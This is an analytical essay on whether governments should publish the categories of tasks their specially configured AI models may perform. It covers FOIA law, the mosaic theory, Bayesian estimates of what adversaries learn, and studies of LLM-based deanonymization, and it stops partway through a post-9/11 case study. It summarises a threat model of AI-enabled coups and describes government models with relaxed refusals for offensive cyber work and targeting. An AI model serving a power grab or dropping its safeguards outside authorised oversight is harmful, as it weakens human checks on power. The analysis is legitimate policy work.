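# The mosaic objection to publishing what government AI systems are permitted to do

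## The proposal to publish categories and the objection to it

The mosaic objection is an argument against telling the public what a government's AI systems may do. It rests on an old idea from intelligence law, that an adversary can piece together harmless facts to uncover a secret, the way small tiles make a picture. The objection applies this idea to a new kind of fact, the list of tasks that an AI model performs for a government agency but refuses to perform for anyone else.

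Developers train the public versions of their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help breaking into computer networks or handling dangerous pathogens. Some government users need that help to do their jobs, so developers supply agencies with models that refuse less. One is Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for US national-security customers. The Pentagon has also signed contracts with several AI companies for military work.

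A *state AI configuration* is the version of a model that a government body receives, together with its training, standing instructions, filters and contract terms. The definition includes all of these because a developer can loosen each one separately. A *relaxed behaviour* is something the configuration will do that the public version refuses or limits. The term describes a difference in permission rather than skill, because the public model may be just as able to write an intrusion tool but refuse to do so.

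*Category disclosure* means publishing the general kinds of behaviour for which restrictions are relaxed, while withholding targets, methods, thresholds and prompts. The list below is an invented example of the level of detail that would be published.

| Published category | Details that would stay classified |
|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis: the model translates, summarises and compares intercepted communications | Languages, the collection programmes that feed the model, the people and groups under study |
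| Offensive cyber assistance: the model helps authorised operators find and exploit software flaws | Target networks, the flaws themselves, success rates, the approvals an operator needs |
| Targeting support: the model estimates weapon effects and ranks possible targets | Weapon types, theatres of operation, the confidence level at which the model may recommend a strike |
| Chemical and biological defence: the model answers questions about dangerous agents | Which agents, how much detail, which laboratories |
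| Foreign influence work: the model drafts messages for audiences abroad | Countries, platforms, false identities, the prompts that operators use |

Readers can also learn from what a list like this leaves out. If a government has promised that its list is complete, and no entry covers the monitoring of domestic political groups, a contractor who sees the model doing that work knows something is wrong. Someone has to be able to check the promise, so advocates usually pair the public list with *tiered disclosure*, in which cleared overseers, such as legislators on intelligence committees, also see the right-hand column.

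### Why publish at all

The proposal stems from a worry about who controls the model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who can refuse to carry out their orders. Replacing those people with AI systems removes that check. A head of state could seize power with few accomplices if they had military AI that obeyed only them, or sole access to AI systems highly capable at hacking and political strategy.

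Their first remedy is a set of rules for government use. AI systems should follow the law, government AI should not serve partisan interests, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Rules that outsiders cannot inspect are weak, so they also call for transparency. For military uses, they want developers to share the full model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, with several independent parties and to publish a redacted version. These parties would include employees of the AI project, executive officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes. Independent auditors would check that the redactions were appropriate. Davidson and his co-authors accept that full publication will sometimes endanger national security.

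Publishing a list of categories would reveal less than publishing a redacted spec, which could keep the document's structure and much of its wording. The list would also offer less protection against a coup, because the phrase "offensive cyber assistance" doesn't show whom the model obeys, and a government intent on abuse would omit the incriminating entry. But it can give legislators, journalists and courts something specific to ask about. A later Forethought post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, explains that this matters because contracts often forbid companies to retain data on how agencies use their models, and legislatures often lack both access and technical capacity. The post recommends systematic requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone ask for federal records. Such requests come up against the doctrine from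 which the mosaic objection takes its name.

### How the theory entered the law

The reasoning appears in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed secrecy agreements, planned to write about the agency, and the government asked the courts to make him submit his manuscripts for review first. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit largely agreed. It reasoned in part that the importance of one piece of information may depend on knowledge of many others, so a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may mean a great deal to someone who knows the wider context. From the start, the argument also held that judges lack that context and should hesitate to second-guess those who have it.

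The mosaic image comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's (NSA) interception of their communications. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of a lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears much of the country's national-security litigation, declined to make the NSA confirm or deny that it had intercepted any particular plaintiff's communications. The judges wrote that modern intelligence gathering resembles the construction of a mosaic more than a cloak-and-dagger affair.

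Two years later the same court applied the idea to FOIA. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the requesters wanted to know what the CIA had paid in legal fees. According to Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*, the court saw no direct danger in the figures but let the agency withhold them because, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, they might help someone identify a covert transaction.

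The Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters sought the names of the researchers and institutions behind MKULTRA, a CIA programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour. The Court held that the agency could withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources, and the institutions' names because an observer might use them to identify the researchers. It added that the CIA director's judgements about such risks deserve "great deference".

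The mosaic objection partly overlaps with a written rule. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs how US officials classify information. It is still in force. The Department of Justice's training slides, *National Security Classification And Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act*, present it as the governing order and state that Presidents Trump and Biden retained it. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the separate items do not reveal.

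The slides distinguish this rule from the mosaic theory, which they attribute to the courts. Compilation concerns what a single document reveals on its own, while the mosaic theory concerns a document that becomes dangerous when a reader combines it with facts that are already public. One of the slides' examples is a log of tracking numbers that contain dates and abbreviated place names. Neither the individual numbers nor the whole log reveals anything sensitive, but a member of the public might have the missing information.

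A list of AI categories could attract either argument. An agency might say that the five entries together reveal the shape of a programme, which is a compilation claim. More probably it would say that the list becomes revealing beside contract notices, job advertisements and the published test scores of the underlying model, and that claim has thinner support in the text of the order. Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, pointed out that earlier language spoke of harm from information "either by itself or in the context of other information". Obama's order dropped the phrase, and courts went on accepting mosaic arguments anyway. (The mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment, the subject of Kerr (2012), *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, is a separate doctrine about when many small acts of surveillance add up to a search.)

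### What a FOIA requester would face

Suppose a journalist asks the Defense Department for the list of relaxed behaviours in a model it uses. The department has two main grounds for refusing. The first, Exemption 1, covers properly classified information. To rely on it, the department must show that an official with classification authority classified the information, that the information falls within one of eight subject areas, and that its release could reasonably be expected to cause damage that the official can identify or describe.

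The department would have little trouble showing that the information falls within one of the order's subject areas, so the dispute would mainly be over damage. The areas include military plans, intelligence methods, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". The information need only "pertain" to one of them, and courts have called that verb undemanding, according to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 1. The order does, however, forbid officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

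Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. In *Sims* that statute was the National Security Act of 1947, which required the CIA's director to protect intelligence sources and methods. An agency using the exemption has to show that the statute qualifies and that the record falls within it. It need not prove that release would do damage, because Congress has already made that judgement. The Justice Department keeps a list of qualifying laws, *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026).

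In 2016 Congress tried to tighten the rules. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The harm requirement adds little to Exemption 1, since classification already requires a prediction of damage. The guide cites a 2021 decision in which the agency's case for classification also satisfied the new standard. Exemption 3 is nearly unaffected, because the harm requirement doesn't apply when another law prohibits disclosure.

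These steps don't take into account what the public would gain from the list. Congress did not require judges to weigh that benefit under Exemption 1 or Exemption 3, so once a judge finds that either applies to the AI categories, the benefit normally doesn't affect the outcome, however strong the case for disclosure. By contrast, Exemption 6 protects people from "clearly unwarranted" invasions of privacy, and judges decide what is unwarranted by weighing privacy against the public interest in disclosure. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a running digest of rulings, describes a March 2026 case about the staff of a federal health office. The agency had named the director and deputy director but withheld 35 other names, and the judge considered how much those names would add to public understanding before siding with the agency.

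The exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not require them to, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) notes. Section 3.1(d) of the executive order also allows an agency head to declassify information if he or she judges that the public interest outweighs the damage, but it gives outsiders no right they can enforce in court. A government can therefore lawfully publish the categories if it wants to, but it would be very hard to force an unwilling one to do so.

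Publishing categories would force a government to disclose less further information than it might fear. A requester can defeat an exemption by showing *official acknowledgement*, meaning that the government has already released the same fact. According to the Justice Department slides, the earlier disclosure must be as specific as the information now sought, must match it, and must be official and documented. Leaks and statements by former officials do not count. A published entry reading "offensive cyber assistance" would not force an agency to release the names of target networks. In a comparable 2017 case mentioned in the guide, a court let the FBI withhold the vendor's name and the price of a tool it had bought to break into a phone, even though the FBI had openly said that it had such a tool.

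### How much courts defer

FOIA's text does not require judges to give the government special trust. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review classification decisions under the Act, but Congress amended it the next year to require that review, overriding President Ford's veto. Congress rejected a softer test that would have upheld any classification with a "reasonable basis", though the conference report told courts to give agency affidavits "substantial weight". Schulhofer argues that this instruction, reinforced by *Sims*, brought the rejected test back in practice. Courts now generally accept an agency's prediction of harm if it is logical or plausible, a practice called *deference* below. In a 2007 ruling quoted in the Justice Department slides, the D.C. Circuit said that "little proof or explanation is required beyond a plausible assertion".

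Mosaic claims easily meet this standard, because they can plausibly be made about nearly any combination of facts. Schulhofer cites a Seventh Circuit decision that let the CIA withhold everything it held from public sources on a subject. The court reasoned that an official separating the sensitive items from the rest might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch. By that reasoning, an agency that can't identify a danger can cite that inability as a reason for secrecy.

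To measure the deference, Perlin collected federal decisions on Exemption 1 issued after Obama's order, taking every case she found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. She scored the government's written declarations from 0 (clearly inadequate) to 3 (clearly adequate), based on how specific they were and whether they explained how release would cause harm. She did this without looking at the outcomes, and ten Yale students who rescored a sample reached the same averages.

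| Quality of the government's declaration | Entries | Withholding upheld | Left open | Government lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76.2%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69.2%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85.4%) | 4 | 2 |

The government won 84 of the 106 entries and lost 5; in the other 17, the court asked for more information or otherwise put off a decision. Declaration quality had no statistically significant effect on the result. Perlin concluded that most courts rubber-stamp the government's claims.

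The raw win rate supports Perlin's argument better than the regression does. With only 21 entries in the bottom group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of declaration quality, and the best declarations did win somewhat more often than the worst. Some entries came from successive rulings in the same lawsuit. Perlin left out cases in which the agency released more records voluntarily, and she did not separate mosaic claims from other Exemption 1 claims. A high win rate could also mean that agencies are usually right. But Perlin gave the government the benefit of the doubt when she rated declarations, and it is hard to explain away the government's wins with 16 of the 21 she still judged clearly inadequate.

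Recent rulings follow the same pattern. In *Husch Blackwell v. Department of Commerce*, decided on April 7, 2026, a law firm sought the final proposals behind decisions to put foreign companies on a public export-restriction list. According to FOIA Advisor's summary, the judge accepted under Exemption 1 that the proposals could reveal intelligence "collection capabilities and targets", enforcement priorities and "strategic insights" into how officials make decisions, and also upheld Exemption 3. The government won on a renewed motion, after the court had called for further briefing, so the review was more than a formality. The government publishes the names of the listed companies but withholds its reasoning, which is roughly the split that category disclosure proposes for AI.

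Judges still do not always defer to the government. In March 2026 a federal judge in western New York refused to reconsider an order requiring the CIA to show material to the court in private, in a case where the agency would not say whether the records existed. Schulhofer, despite his criticism, found that American judges have compelled the release of important national-security information more often than people might expect.

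### What the critics dispute

Hardly anyone denies that separate facts can reveal more when combined. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, the first detailed study of the doctrine, called the theory "essentially valid". He objected that agencies had begun to assert it more aggressively after September 11, 2001, in forms that nobody could falsify, and that it fit poorly with a statute meant to favour openness. He wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely than they had.

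In WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 radio interview, Pozen said that a requester has almost nothing to rebut if the government claims that unknown adversaries might use a fact in some unknown way. He also said that people always combine new information with what they already know, so every secrecy case is in a sense a mosaic case, and an agency's argument should not get extra weight for using the metaphor.

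According to Pozen, the government had by then lost only one FOIA case in which it used the mosaic theory. In that case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of warrants that let agents search a place without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could study the pattern of use and adjust. The court did its own analysis, found the claim too weak and ordered release. Like a request for AI categories, the reporter's request sought a general description of a power, not details of any operation.

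Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, drew the distinction that most helps to clarify the dispute. As a statement about the world, the theory is uncontroversial, since insignificant information may become significant in combination. But governments usually offer it as an argument for withholding a record or silencing a speaker, and that use is controversial. Someone who accepts the statement still needs to know whether this particular piece of information adds anything significant, whether the adversary holds the related pieces, and whether the harm outweighs what the public loses. A court applying the logical-or-plausible standard can leave the first two questions only partly answered, and under Exemptions 1 and 3 it normally never reaches the third.

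### The objection as an argument

An objector who wants to persuade people outside a courtroom cannot rely on deference, because it settles who decides but not whether the decision is right. The objector also cannot argue that any fact might be a tile in the mosaic, because that would justify withholding everything. The version of the objection worth testing makes claims specifically about AI categories and accepts that overseers should see the full configuration. It also uses the term *baseline* for what an adversary already knows or believes before a given disclosure.

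1. Agencies ask for relaxed behaviours that they intend to use, and they keep the ones that work. A confirmed category is therefore evidence of both purpose and capability.
2. Adversaries already hold related facts, including contract notices, budgets, job advertisements, leaks, traces of past operations and the measured abilities of the public model.
3. An official list adds to that baseline. It turns suspicion into certainty, and each later change to it may show when a new capability arrived or an old one failed.
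4. From the combination, a competent adversary can infer something secret that neither the list nor the other facts would reveal alone.
5. The adversary can act on the inference, for example by securing a network, changing how its people communicate or feeding false material to the model.
6. Officials who know the secret programme, and know something of what the adversary has collected, can judge this risk better than outsiders can, and no one can take back a published list.
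7. Cleared overseers can receive the categories and the details in confidence, which secures most of the accountability that publication promises.
8. The remaining benefit of telling the public is smaller than the expected harm. The government should therefore withhold even the list of categories.

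## What an adversary learns from a category label

According to steps 3 and 4 of the objection, an official list adds to what adversaries already know, and they can work out something secret from the combination. Probability theory can give rough estimates of both effects. The worked examples below use invented figures, so they can't establish how dangerous a real list would be, but they show when the objection holds.

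### Four levels of disclosure

Suppose a government publishes the entry "offensive cyber assistance". A foreign intelligence officer would want to know whether the capability exists, whether the rules permit its use, how the developer and the agency have configured the model, and where operators are using it.

| Level | Invented example | What an adversary could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can find unknown flaws in router software | Spend more on network defence in general |
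| Permission | Authorised operators may ask it to | Expect such attacks, protest, adopt the same policy |
| Configuration | The model acts without human approval above a set confidence level | Build decoys that push its confidence above or below that level |
| Use | Operators are working against one port authority's network | Repair or disconnect that network |

The entry states what is permitted, and the officer has to infer everything else. The capability's existence is easy to infer, since agencies rarely ask a developer to lift a restriction on something the model can't do. The officer may well have known it already, because anyone can measure the public model's skill at related tasks. The entry reveals little about configuration except that the model refuses less. It reveals nothing about use, because the government would print the same words whichever network its operators were attacking.

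Computer scientists drew similar distinctions when they studied how database users might infer records they had no clearance to see. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 review by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, separates direct disclosure from inference and grades the inferences. In a deductive inference, the secret follows by proof from the visible facts. In an abductive one, the proof works if the adversary assumes some further facts. In a probabilistic one, the visible facts make the secret more likely than its owner can accept. Inferring a capability from a label is usually probabilistic, so it matters how much the label changes the adversary's belief.

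### What one label adds to the baseline

Say that an adversary is 95% sure that a state uses AI for offensive cyber work. If the state does, the label would appear on its list with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the label might still appear, perhaps as a bluff or a plan, with probability 0.05. Then the label appears. Bayes' rule gives the adversary's new belief:

P(true | label) = (0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.855 / 0.8575 ≈ 0.997

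The adversary's belief rises from 95% to about 99.7%. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *p*, the formula is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The adversary's uncertainty falls from 0.29 bits to 0.03, so the adversary gains about a quarter of a bit of information.

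Suppose the operators might be attacking any of the adversary's 20 systems, all equally likely, and a leaked detail about use narrows them to 2. The adversary gains log₂ 20 − log₂ 2, or 3.3 bits, about thirteen times as much as from the label. Its engineers can also inspect two systems far more thoroughly than twenty.

The label adds so little because the adversary was nearly sure beforehand. For a less familiar category, such as drafting messages for foreign audiences, the adversary might start at 20%. With the same two likelihoods, the label would raise that belief to 82%. Uncertainty would fall only from 0.72 bits to 0.68, because the adversary would have moved from fairly confident doubt to fairly confident belief. Anyone assessing a list therefore has to look at how far beliefs move as well as how much uncertainty remains. An agency would have a much better case for withholding the entry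 on foreign messages than the whole list.

The result also depends on how governments write their lists. If officials routinely padded them with categories they didn't use, so that the cyber label appeared half the time even when no such work existed, an adversary's confidence that the work existed would rise from 95% to only about 97%. Padding would protect secrets by making the list less truthful, which defeats the purpose of publishing it.

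The number of bits an adversary learns does not measure the harm that could result. One bit is enough to identify which of two officials is an informer, and that could get someone killed, while an adversary could learn dozens of bits about an agency's furniture without doing any damage.

### How harmless facts combine

The objector replies that this arithmetic covers only the label by itself, while the mosaic theory is about combinations. The theory is right in principle, as a small example shows. Let A and B be two independent tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1. Let the secret S be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match.

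| A | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who learns only A or only B still faces even odds on S, because the other could be either value. Someone who learns both knows S. A reviewer who examined A and B separately would correctly find that each reveals nothing about S, clear both for release, and thereby disclose S. The one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, relies on the same property, because the scrambled message and the key are each random noise without the other.

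Facts about governments seldom fit together that perfectly, but they sometimes fit together in part. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) recounts two examples. In 1951, a study at Yale used only public sources to reproduce most of a classified order of battle, the list of a military's units and their organisation. Later, US investigators found that routine flight filings had let an adversary anticipate a third of American bombing missions. Changes to the procedures cut the share to one in twenty.

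There is a limit, though, to what a label can contribute to any mosaic. On average, it can't supply more information about a secret than the adversary's own uncertainty about whether the label would appear. In symbols:

I(S; L | K) ≤ H(L | K)

Here S is the secret, L is whether the label appears, and K is everything the adversary already holds. The left side is the average information that L adds about S, and the right side is the adversary's uncertainty about L. In the cyber example, the adversary expects the label with probability 0.8575, which leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty. Narrowing 20 systems to 2 takes 3.3 bits. The label can't supply that much on average, whatever facts it is combined with, so most of the information has to come from those other facts.

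The exclusive-or example shows why. Suppose A is the fact that the state does cyber work, which the label discloses, and a leak has given the adversary B. Before the government publishes anything, the adversary is already 95% sure of A and therefore 95% sure of the secret, S. Publication raises both figures to 99.7%. If the adversary had started at 50% on A, an accurate label would have revealed the entire secret.

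This bound does not fully answer the objection, because it applies to averages and an unexpected entry can carry more information than an expected one. Other facts may also have already narrowed the candidates to two, in which case a fraction of a bit matters a great deal. But an objector who relies on such facts has to describe them, at least to a cleared overseer, because the danger comes mainly from them.

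Database researchers made a similar demand from the practical side. They used the term "aggregation problem" for cases where a collection is more sensitive than any item in it, which the executive order's compilation rule addresses. Their standard example was an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is secret even though each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues insist that the owner decide what it is trying to hide before making any rule about collections. The agency might want to hide the size of its staff, the strength of one office or the names of people with unusual skills, and each aim would justify a different rule. Some researchers they cite went further and considered rules based on the size of a collection fundamentally unsound.

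Another of their examples is closer to AI procurement. The names of companies and government agencies are public, but the fact that a particular company works for a particular agency may be secret. A list of categories without supplier names does not reveal that link. If an entry named the developer supplying offensive cyber assistance and the unit receiving it, readers would learn the link directly, and the case against publishing it would not need a mosaic argument.

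*Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) turned the demand into a method. The owner of the data names specific secrets, and the system tracks how much of each one it has disclosed. It can then detect a user who splits a suspicious request into many small ones, or who disguises requests whose answers "nibble" at the secret. A government could try something similar with a category list. Officials would write down the secrets they worry about exposing, such as the networks under attack, and record how far each edition of the list, contract notice and press statement narrows the possibilities. If they can't name a secret that an entry endangers, an overseer can't check step 4 of the objection for that entry.

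The method works less well outside a database. A database can log every query, but a government doesn't know everything that an adversary has collected. Ashby and colleagues point out that much of the research assumed all the relevant information was in the database, whereas real adversaries also use outside knowledge and common sense. This gap gives some support to step 6, the claim that officials with intelligence about the adversary can judge the risk better than outsiders, though they would still be estimating.

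### Omissions and new editions

The examples so far have concerned labels that appear. Ashby and colleagues write that people also draw inferences from the absence of data and from data that disappear or change over time. An adversary can therefore learn from categories that are missing from a list, and from those that are later removed or changed.

If the label is missing, the adversary who is 95% sure about offensive cyber work becomes 67% sure, and its uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 0.92. A government might welcome that increase. Belief stays as high as 67% because this list omits real work one time in ten. If independent auditors checked the list and the chance of error in each direction fell to 1%, a missing label would cut the adversary's belief from 95% to 16%, and the adversary could then move its defenders elsewhere.

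This is a problem for advocates of publication, because the completeness that would let a contractor notice undeclared work also lets an adversary learn more from the gaps. A government with a weak programme may have more to lose than one with a strong programme, because a gap can expose what its agencies can't do.

A gap in a published list is easier to interpret when it has only one plausible explanation. In the economic research that Al Ameen summarises, audiences read meaning into silence, except when they are unsure whether the silent party has anything to disclose or when disclosure is costly. A missing AI category could mean that the model lacks the skill, that lawyers forbade the work or that no agency asked for it. It could also mean that the public model already does the task, so the developer has no restriction to relax. Broad categories preserve this ambiguity. If "cyber operations"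 covers both defence and attack, almost every large military will list it, and an adversary can't tell from the list whether a given military uses AI for attack.

Changes between editions can reveal more than either edition alone. Suppose a government gains a new capability during the year, with every week equally likely. If it updates its list that same week, an adversary learns which week it was, which is log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits of information. With quarterly editions, the adversary learns only the quarter, which is 2 bits. An annual edition doesn't narrow down the week within the year.

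Dates help an adversary because they can be matched with many other records. If "chemical and biological defence" appeared on the list in the same week that the government announced one new AI supplier, readers would guess that the entry referred to that supplier's model. In an annual edition, the entry could relate to any contract, software update or staff change that year, so the supplier would be harder to identify.

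Outsiders already compare versions of public texts in this way. Al Ameen, who treats the rewording of a policy as itself a disclosure, cites a January 2024 news report that OpenAI had deleted a ban on military use from its rules for ChatGPT. Outsiders can do the same with the two versions of OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

Fixed dates help only if officials keep to them, since an unscheduled edition would suggest that something had changed. Each edition could also cover everything permitted at any time in the preceding twelve months. An entry would then stay on the list for a while after the agency stopped the work, and its removal wouldn't show when a capability failed. Broad categories also reduce the number of changes, because a new tool for finding software flaws already fits under "cyber operations".

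Both measures have drawbacks. The public might wait a year to learn of a new permission, though cleared overseers could hear of it at once. A category can also be too broad. An entry reading "national-security tasks" would never change or be missing, but no contractor could use it to recognise undeclared work. Splitting "cyber operations" into defensive and offensive work would tell the public something important, and in the first worked example it told the adversary very little. A similar split would give away more if it revealed a capability that nobody suspected.

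### Whether AI makes assembly cheaper

Courts developed the mosaic theory when assembling a mosaic took trained analysts and a lot of time. *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) gave an early warning that language models might change this. Klein, who once chaired the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism, argued that models suit the task. A model might notice clues that people would overlook, such as officials' habit of using certain adjectives for one technology. It would also let a small group of analysts get through far more documents.

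Most of the dangers Klein described arise from redaction, the blacking out of words. The size of the box shows roughly how long the hidden text is, the surrounding sentences supply context, and a later release with fewer boxes lets an adversary check guesses against the original words. He also discussed an alternative used by some Canadian oversight bodies, which replace secret passages with a general phrase in square brackets. A category label is close to that bracketed phrase, but without the surrounding document. Klein worried that text that is safe today may not be safe from next year's models, but he called a drastic cut in transparency "deeply misguided" because intelligence agencies depend on public trust.

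The argument returned in April 2026, when Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, in Homeland Security Today, described a graduate thesis about FOIA. The thesis, *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, is by Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Her starting point is that requesters don't have to say who they are working for or why they want the records. She argues that sophisticated actors exploit this with large requests and strategic lawsuits, then combine the results to rebuild sensitive law-enforcement databases. She would update the law to cover aggregation and have agencies use AI to test each release before making it. Her concern is with bulk data, in which thousands of rows can be matched with thousands of others. A five-line list has no rows to match, but her proposal to test releases first would suit it well.

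*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models assemble scattered facts. The study used 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each member's posts, removed names and links, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent identified 226 of them correctly and got 25 wrong, costing $1 to $4 per profile.

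In a larger test, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. When tuned so that 99% of its proposed matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the true matches. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

Their experiment with film fans comes closest to measuring the mosaic effect, because users who mentioned more films were much easier to identify. The team split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts and had the system pair them up again, this time allowing 10% of its matches to be wrong. It succeeded for 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both accounts, and for 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

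In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists and let it search the web. The best version of the agent collected about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, 93% of them correct. Human experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all correct. The agent cost under $3 per person.

Some of the agent's findings were what the paper calls "aggregated mosaic information", meaning conclusions that no single source contains. In its example, someone posts a conference acceptance letter with the name hidden, then mentions eating near campus in another post that shows the city. If that city has only one university, the conference's public list of accepted papers may supply the name. The agent's total also includes facts that web pages stated outright, so it doesn't show how much of the information had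 to be pieced together.

These results support step 4 of the objection in one respect, because assembly used to require a skilled investigator and now costs a few dollars. Lermen and colleagues add that the models use the same clues an investigator would, and that the main change is in cost. People who had linked their accounts or built up public academic records were easier to identify than most.

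### From personal profiles to category labels

The people in these studies had left dozens or hundreds of specific traces, and in most of the tests the researchers knew that a correct answer existed in public. A category list meets neither condition. Many large militaries could truthfully publish the same five entries, so an entry, like a film that nearly every user has seen, does little to distinguish one from another. And the configuration of a classified model may not be recoverable from any public source.

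Al Ameen tested something closer to that situation, in which organisations have facts they would rather keep private. The study created 16 fictional firms, each with a public record covering 18 months, and 128 questions that a rival might ask. Four language models and two versions of Al Ameen's rule-based analyser read each firm's whole record. For 56 of the questions, no reader gave a correct answer for any firm. No reader attempted 19 of those 56, including who ultimately owned the firm, how many months of cash it had left and which company it planned to buy.

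A program that gave the most common answer to each question without reading anything got 479 of 1,842 answers right. The language models, which could decline to answer, got between 55 and 212. Al Ameen argues that a correct answer doesn't prove a leak. If few firms are about to be bought, "no" is usually right even without information from the record. Similarly, if an adversary is 95% sure of a state's cyber programme and turns out to be right, the list may not have contributed.

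The models also cited evidence that didn't support their answers. Al Ameen had judges check correct answers that came with accurate quotations. The quotation established the answer in 65% of cases for the best model and 3% for the worst. When the study added articles that plainly stated many of the facts, those shares rose to 90% and 48%. A foreign agency that automated its mosaics would therefore need people to check them, especially where the public record is thin.

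The same study offers some evidence for broad wording. Al Ameen planted 188 facts in the firms' records, then made the sentence containing each one vaguer but still true. "Board of directors", for example, became "senior governance". Before the rewriting, the four models recovered between 114 and 158 of the facts. Afterwards, none recovered more than one. Deleting the sentences worked equally well but left visible gaps.

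Al Ameen calls this an easy case because each fact appeared in only one place, whereas a real secret may have left traces in several. Even so, the models approximated one hidden fact from an unaltered sentence nearby. An official who writes "cyber operations" on the list hides little if a job advertisement describes the offensive tool.

Traces of that kind can be far more specific than a label. Al Ameen's software also read the public logs of web security certificates for Palantir, a data-analysis company with military customers. It found 483 numbered hosts for the company's Foundry platform, up from 38 in October 2023, spread over 19 region codes. The certificates revealed the number of deployments and its growth, although nobody had written about either.

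Easier assembly of scattered facts therefore makes the facts surrounding a category list more dangerous, including any detail that a careless official adds to an entry. But it also helps adversaries predict the entries before publication, and under the bound above, a label that everyone expects can add almost nothing to what they know. If a model can already infer offensive cyber work from contract notices and job advertisements, publishing that category reveals less than it would have in 1980. Better models do not reduce what adversaries learn from entries that the public record gives no hint of.

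Cost also matters less for the adversaries that worry governments most. Investigators used to reserve this kind of manual work for valuable targets, and a major power's military programmes have always been valuable to its rivals. The largest change may be for smaller states, criminal groups and lone researchers, who couldn't previously afford the analysts. Klein's argument about scale still applies to large intelligence services, however, because even they have a limited number of people who know the American system well.

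None of these experiments compared an adversary who had a category list with one who didn't. A government could run that comparison. Cleared staff would write questions about the configuration and use of a real system, give AI agents the public record with and without the draft list, and count how many more questions the agents answered correctly with the list. They would have to repeat the test many times because results vary from one run to the next. When Al Ameen added only neutral sentences to the firms' records, each model recovered between 10 and 33 facts it had missed before, purely through this variation.

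## Detainee names and closed hearings after September 2001

After September 11, 2001, American judges had to assess mosaic claims without any such test. The FBI and other agencies questioned more than a thousand people about the attacks and took many of them into custody. On November 5 the Justice Department published its last running total, 1,182 detainees. The government eventually held more than 700 people for immigration violations and 134 on federal criminal charges. It would not say how many it held as material witnesses, people a judge lets the government detain because they may have evidence.

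On September 21 Michael Creppy, the chief immigration judge, ordered his colleagues to close every hearing in what the department called "special interest" cases. Reporters and relatives could not attend, and court staff could not confirm that a case was on the schedule. In October a coalition led by the Center for National Security Studies, a civil-liberties group, filed a FOIA request for the names of the detainees and their lawyers, and the dates and places of arrest and detention. It cited press reports of mistreatment, which it said raised questions about imprisonment without probable cause and interference with the right to a lawyer.

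The department refused most of the request, but it had already released the birthplaces of immigration detainees, the charges against them and the dates of those charges. For most of the criminal defendants it had also released names and lawyers. James Reynolds, who headed the department's Terrorism and Violent Crime Section, argued in a sworn statement in January 2002 that the public already knew how many people the government had detained and on what charges, and that names would add little (Reynolds 2002, *Declaration of James Reynolds*). The department had thus published the general picture and made its mosaic claim about the particulars it withheld, much as advocates of category disclosure would have governments publish the general picture and withhold the particulars with AI.

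### What officials said the names would reveal

Reynolds defended keeping the names secret, and Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, defended closing the hearings. The table lists their main inferences. The middle column gives the second piece of the mosaic, which they sometimes left unstated.

| Fact | Combined with | What an adversary could work out |
|---|---|---|
| A detainee's name | The organisation's knowledge of its own members | Who is in custody, and whether another cell should take over a plot |
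| Date and place of arrest | The same facts about other detainees | Where investigators are concentrating and how the inquiry has moved |
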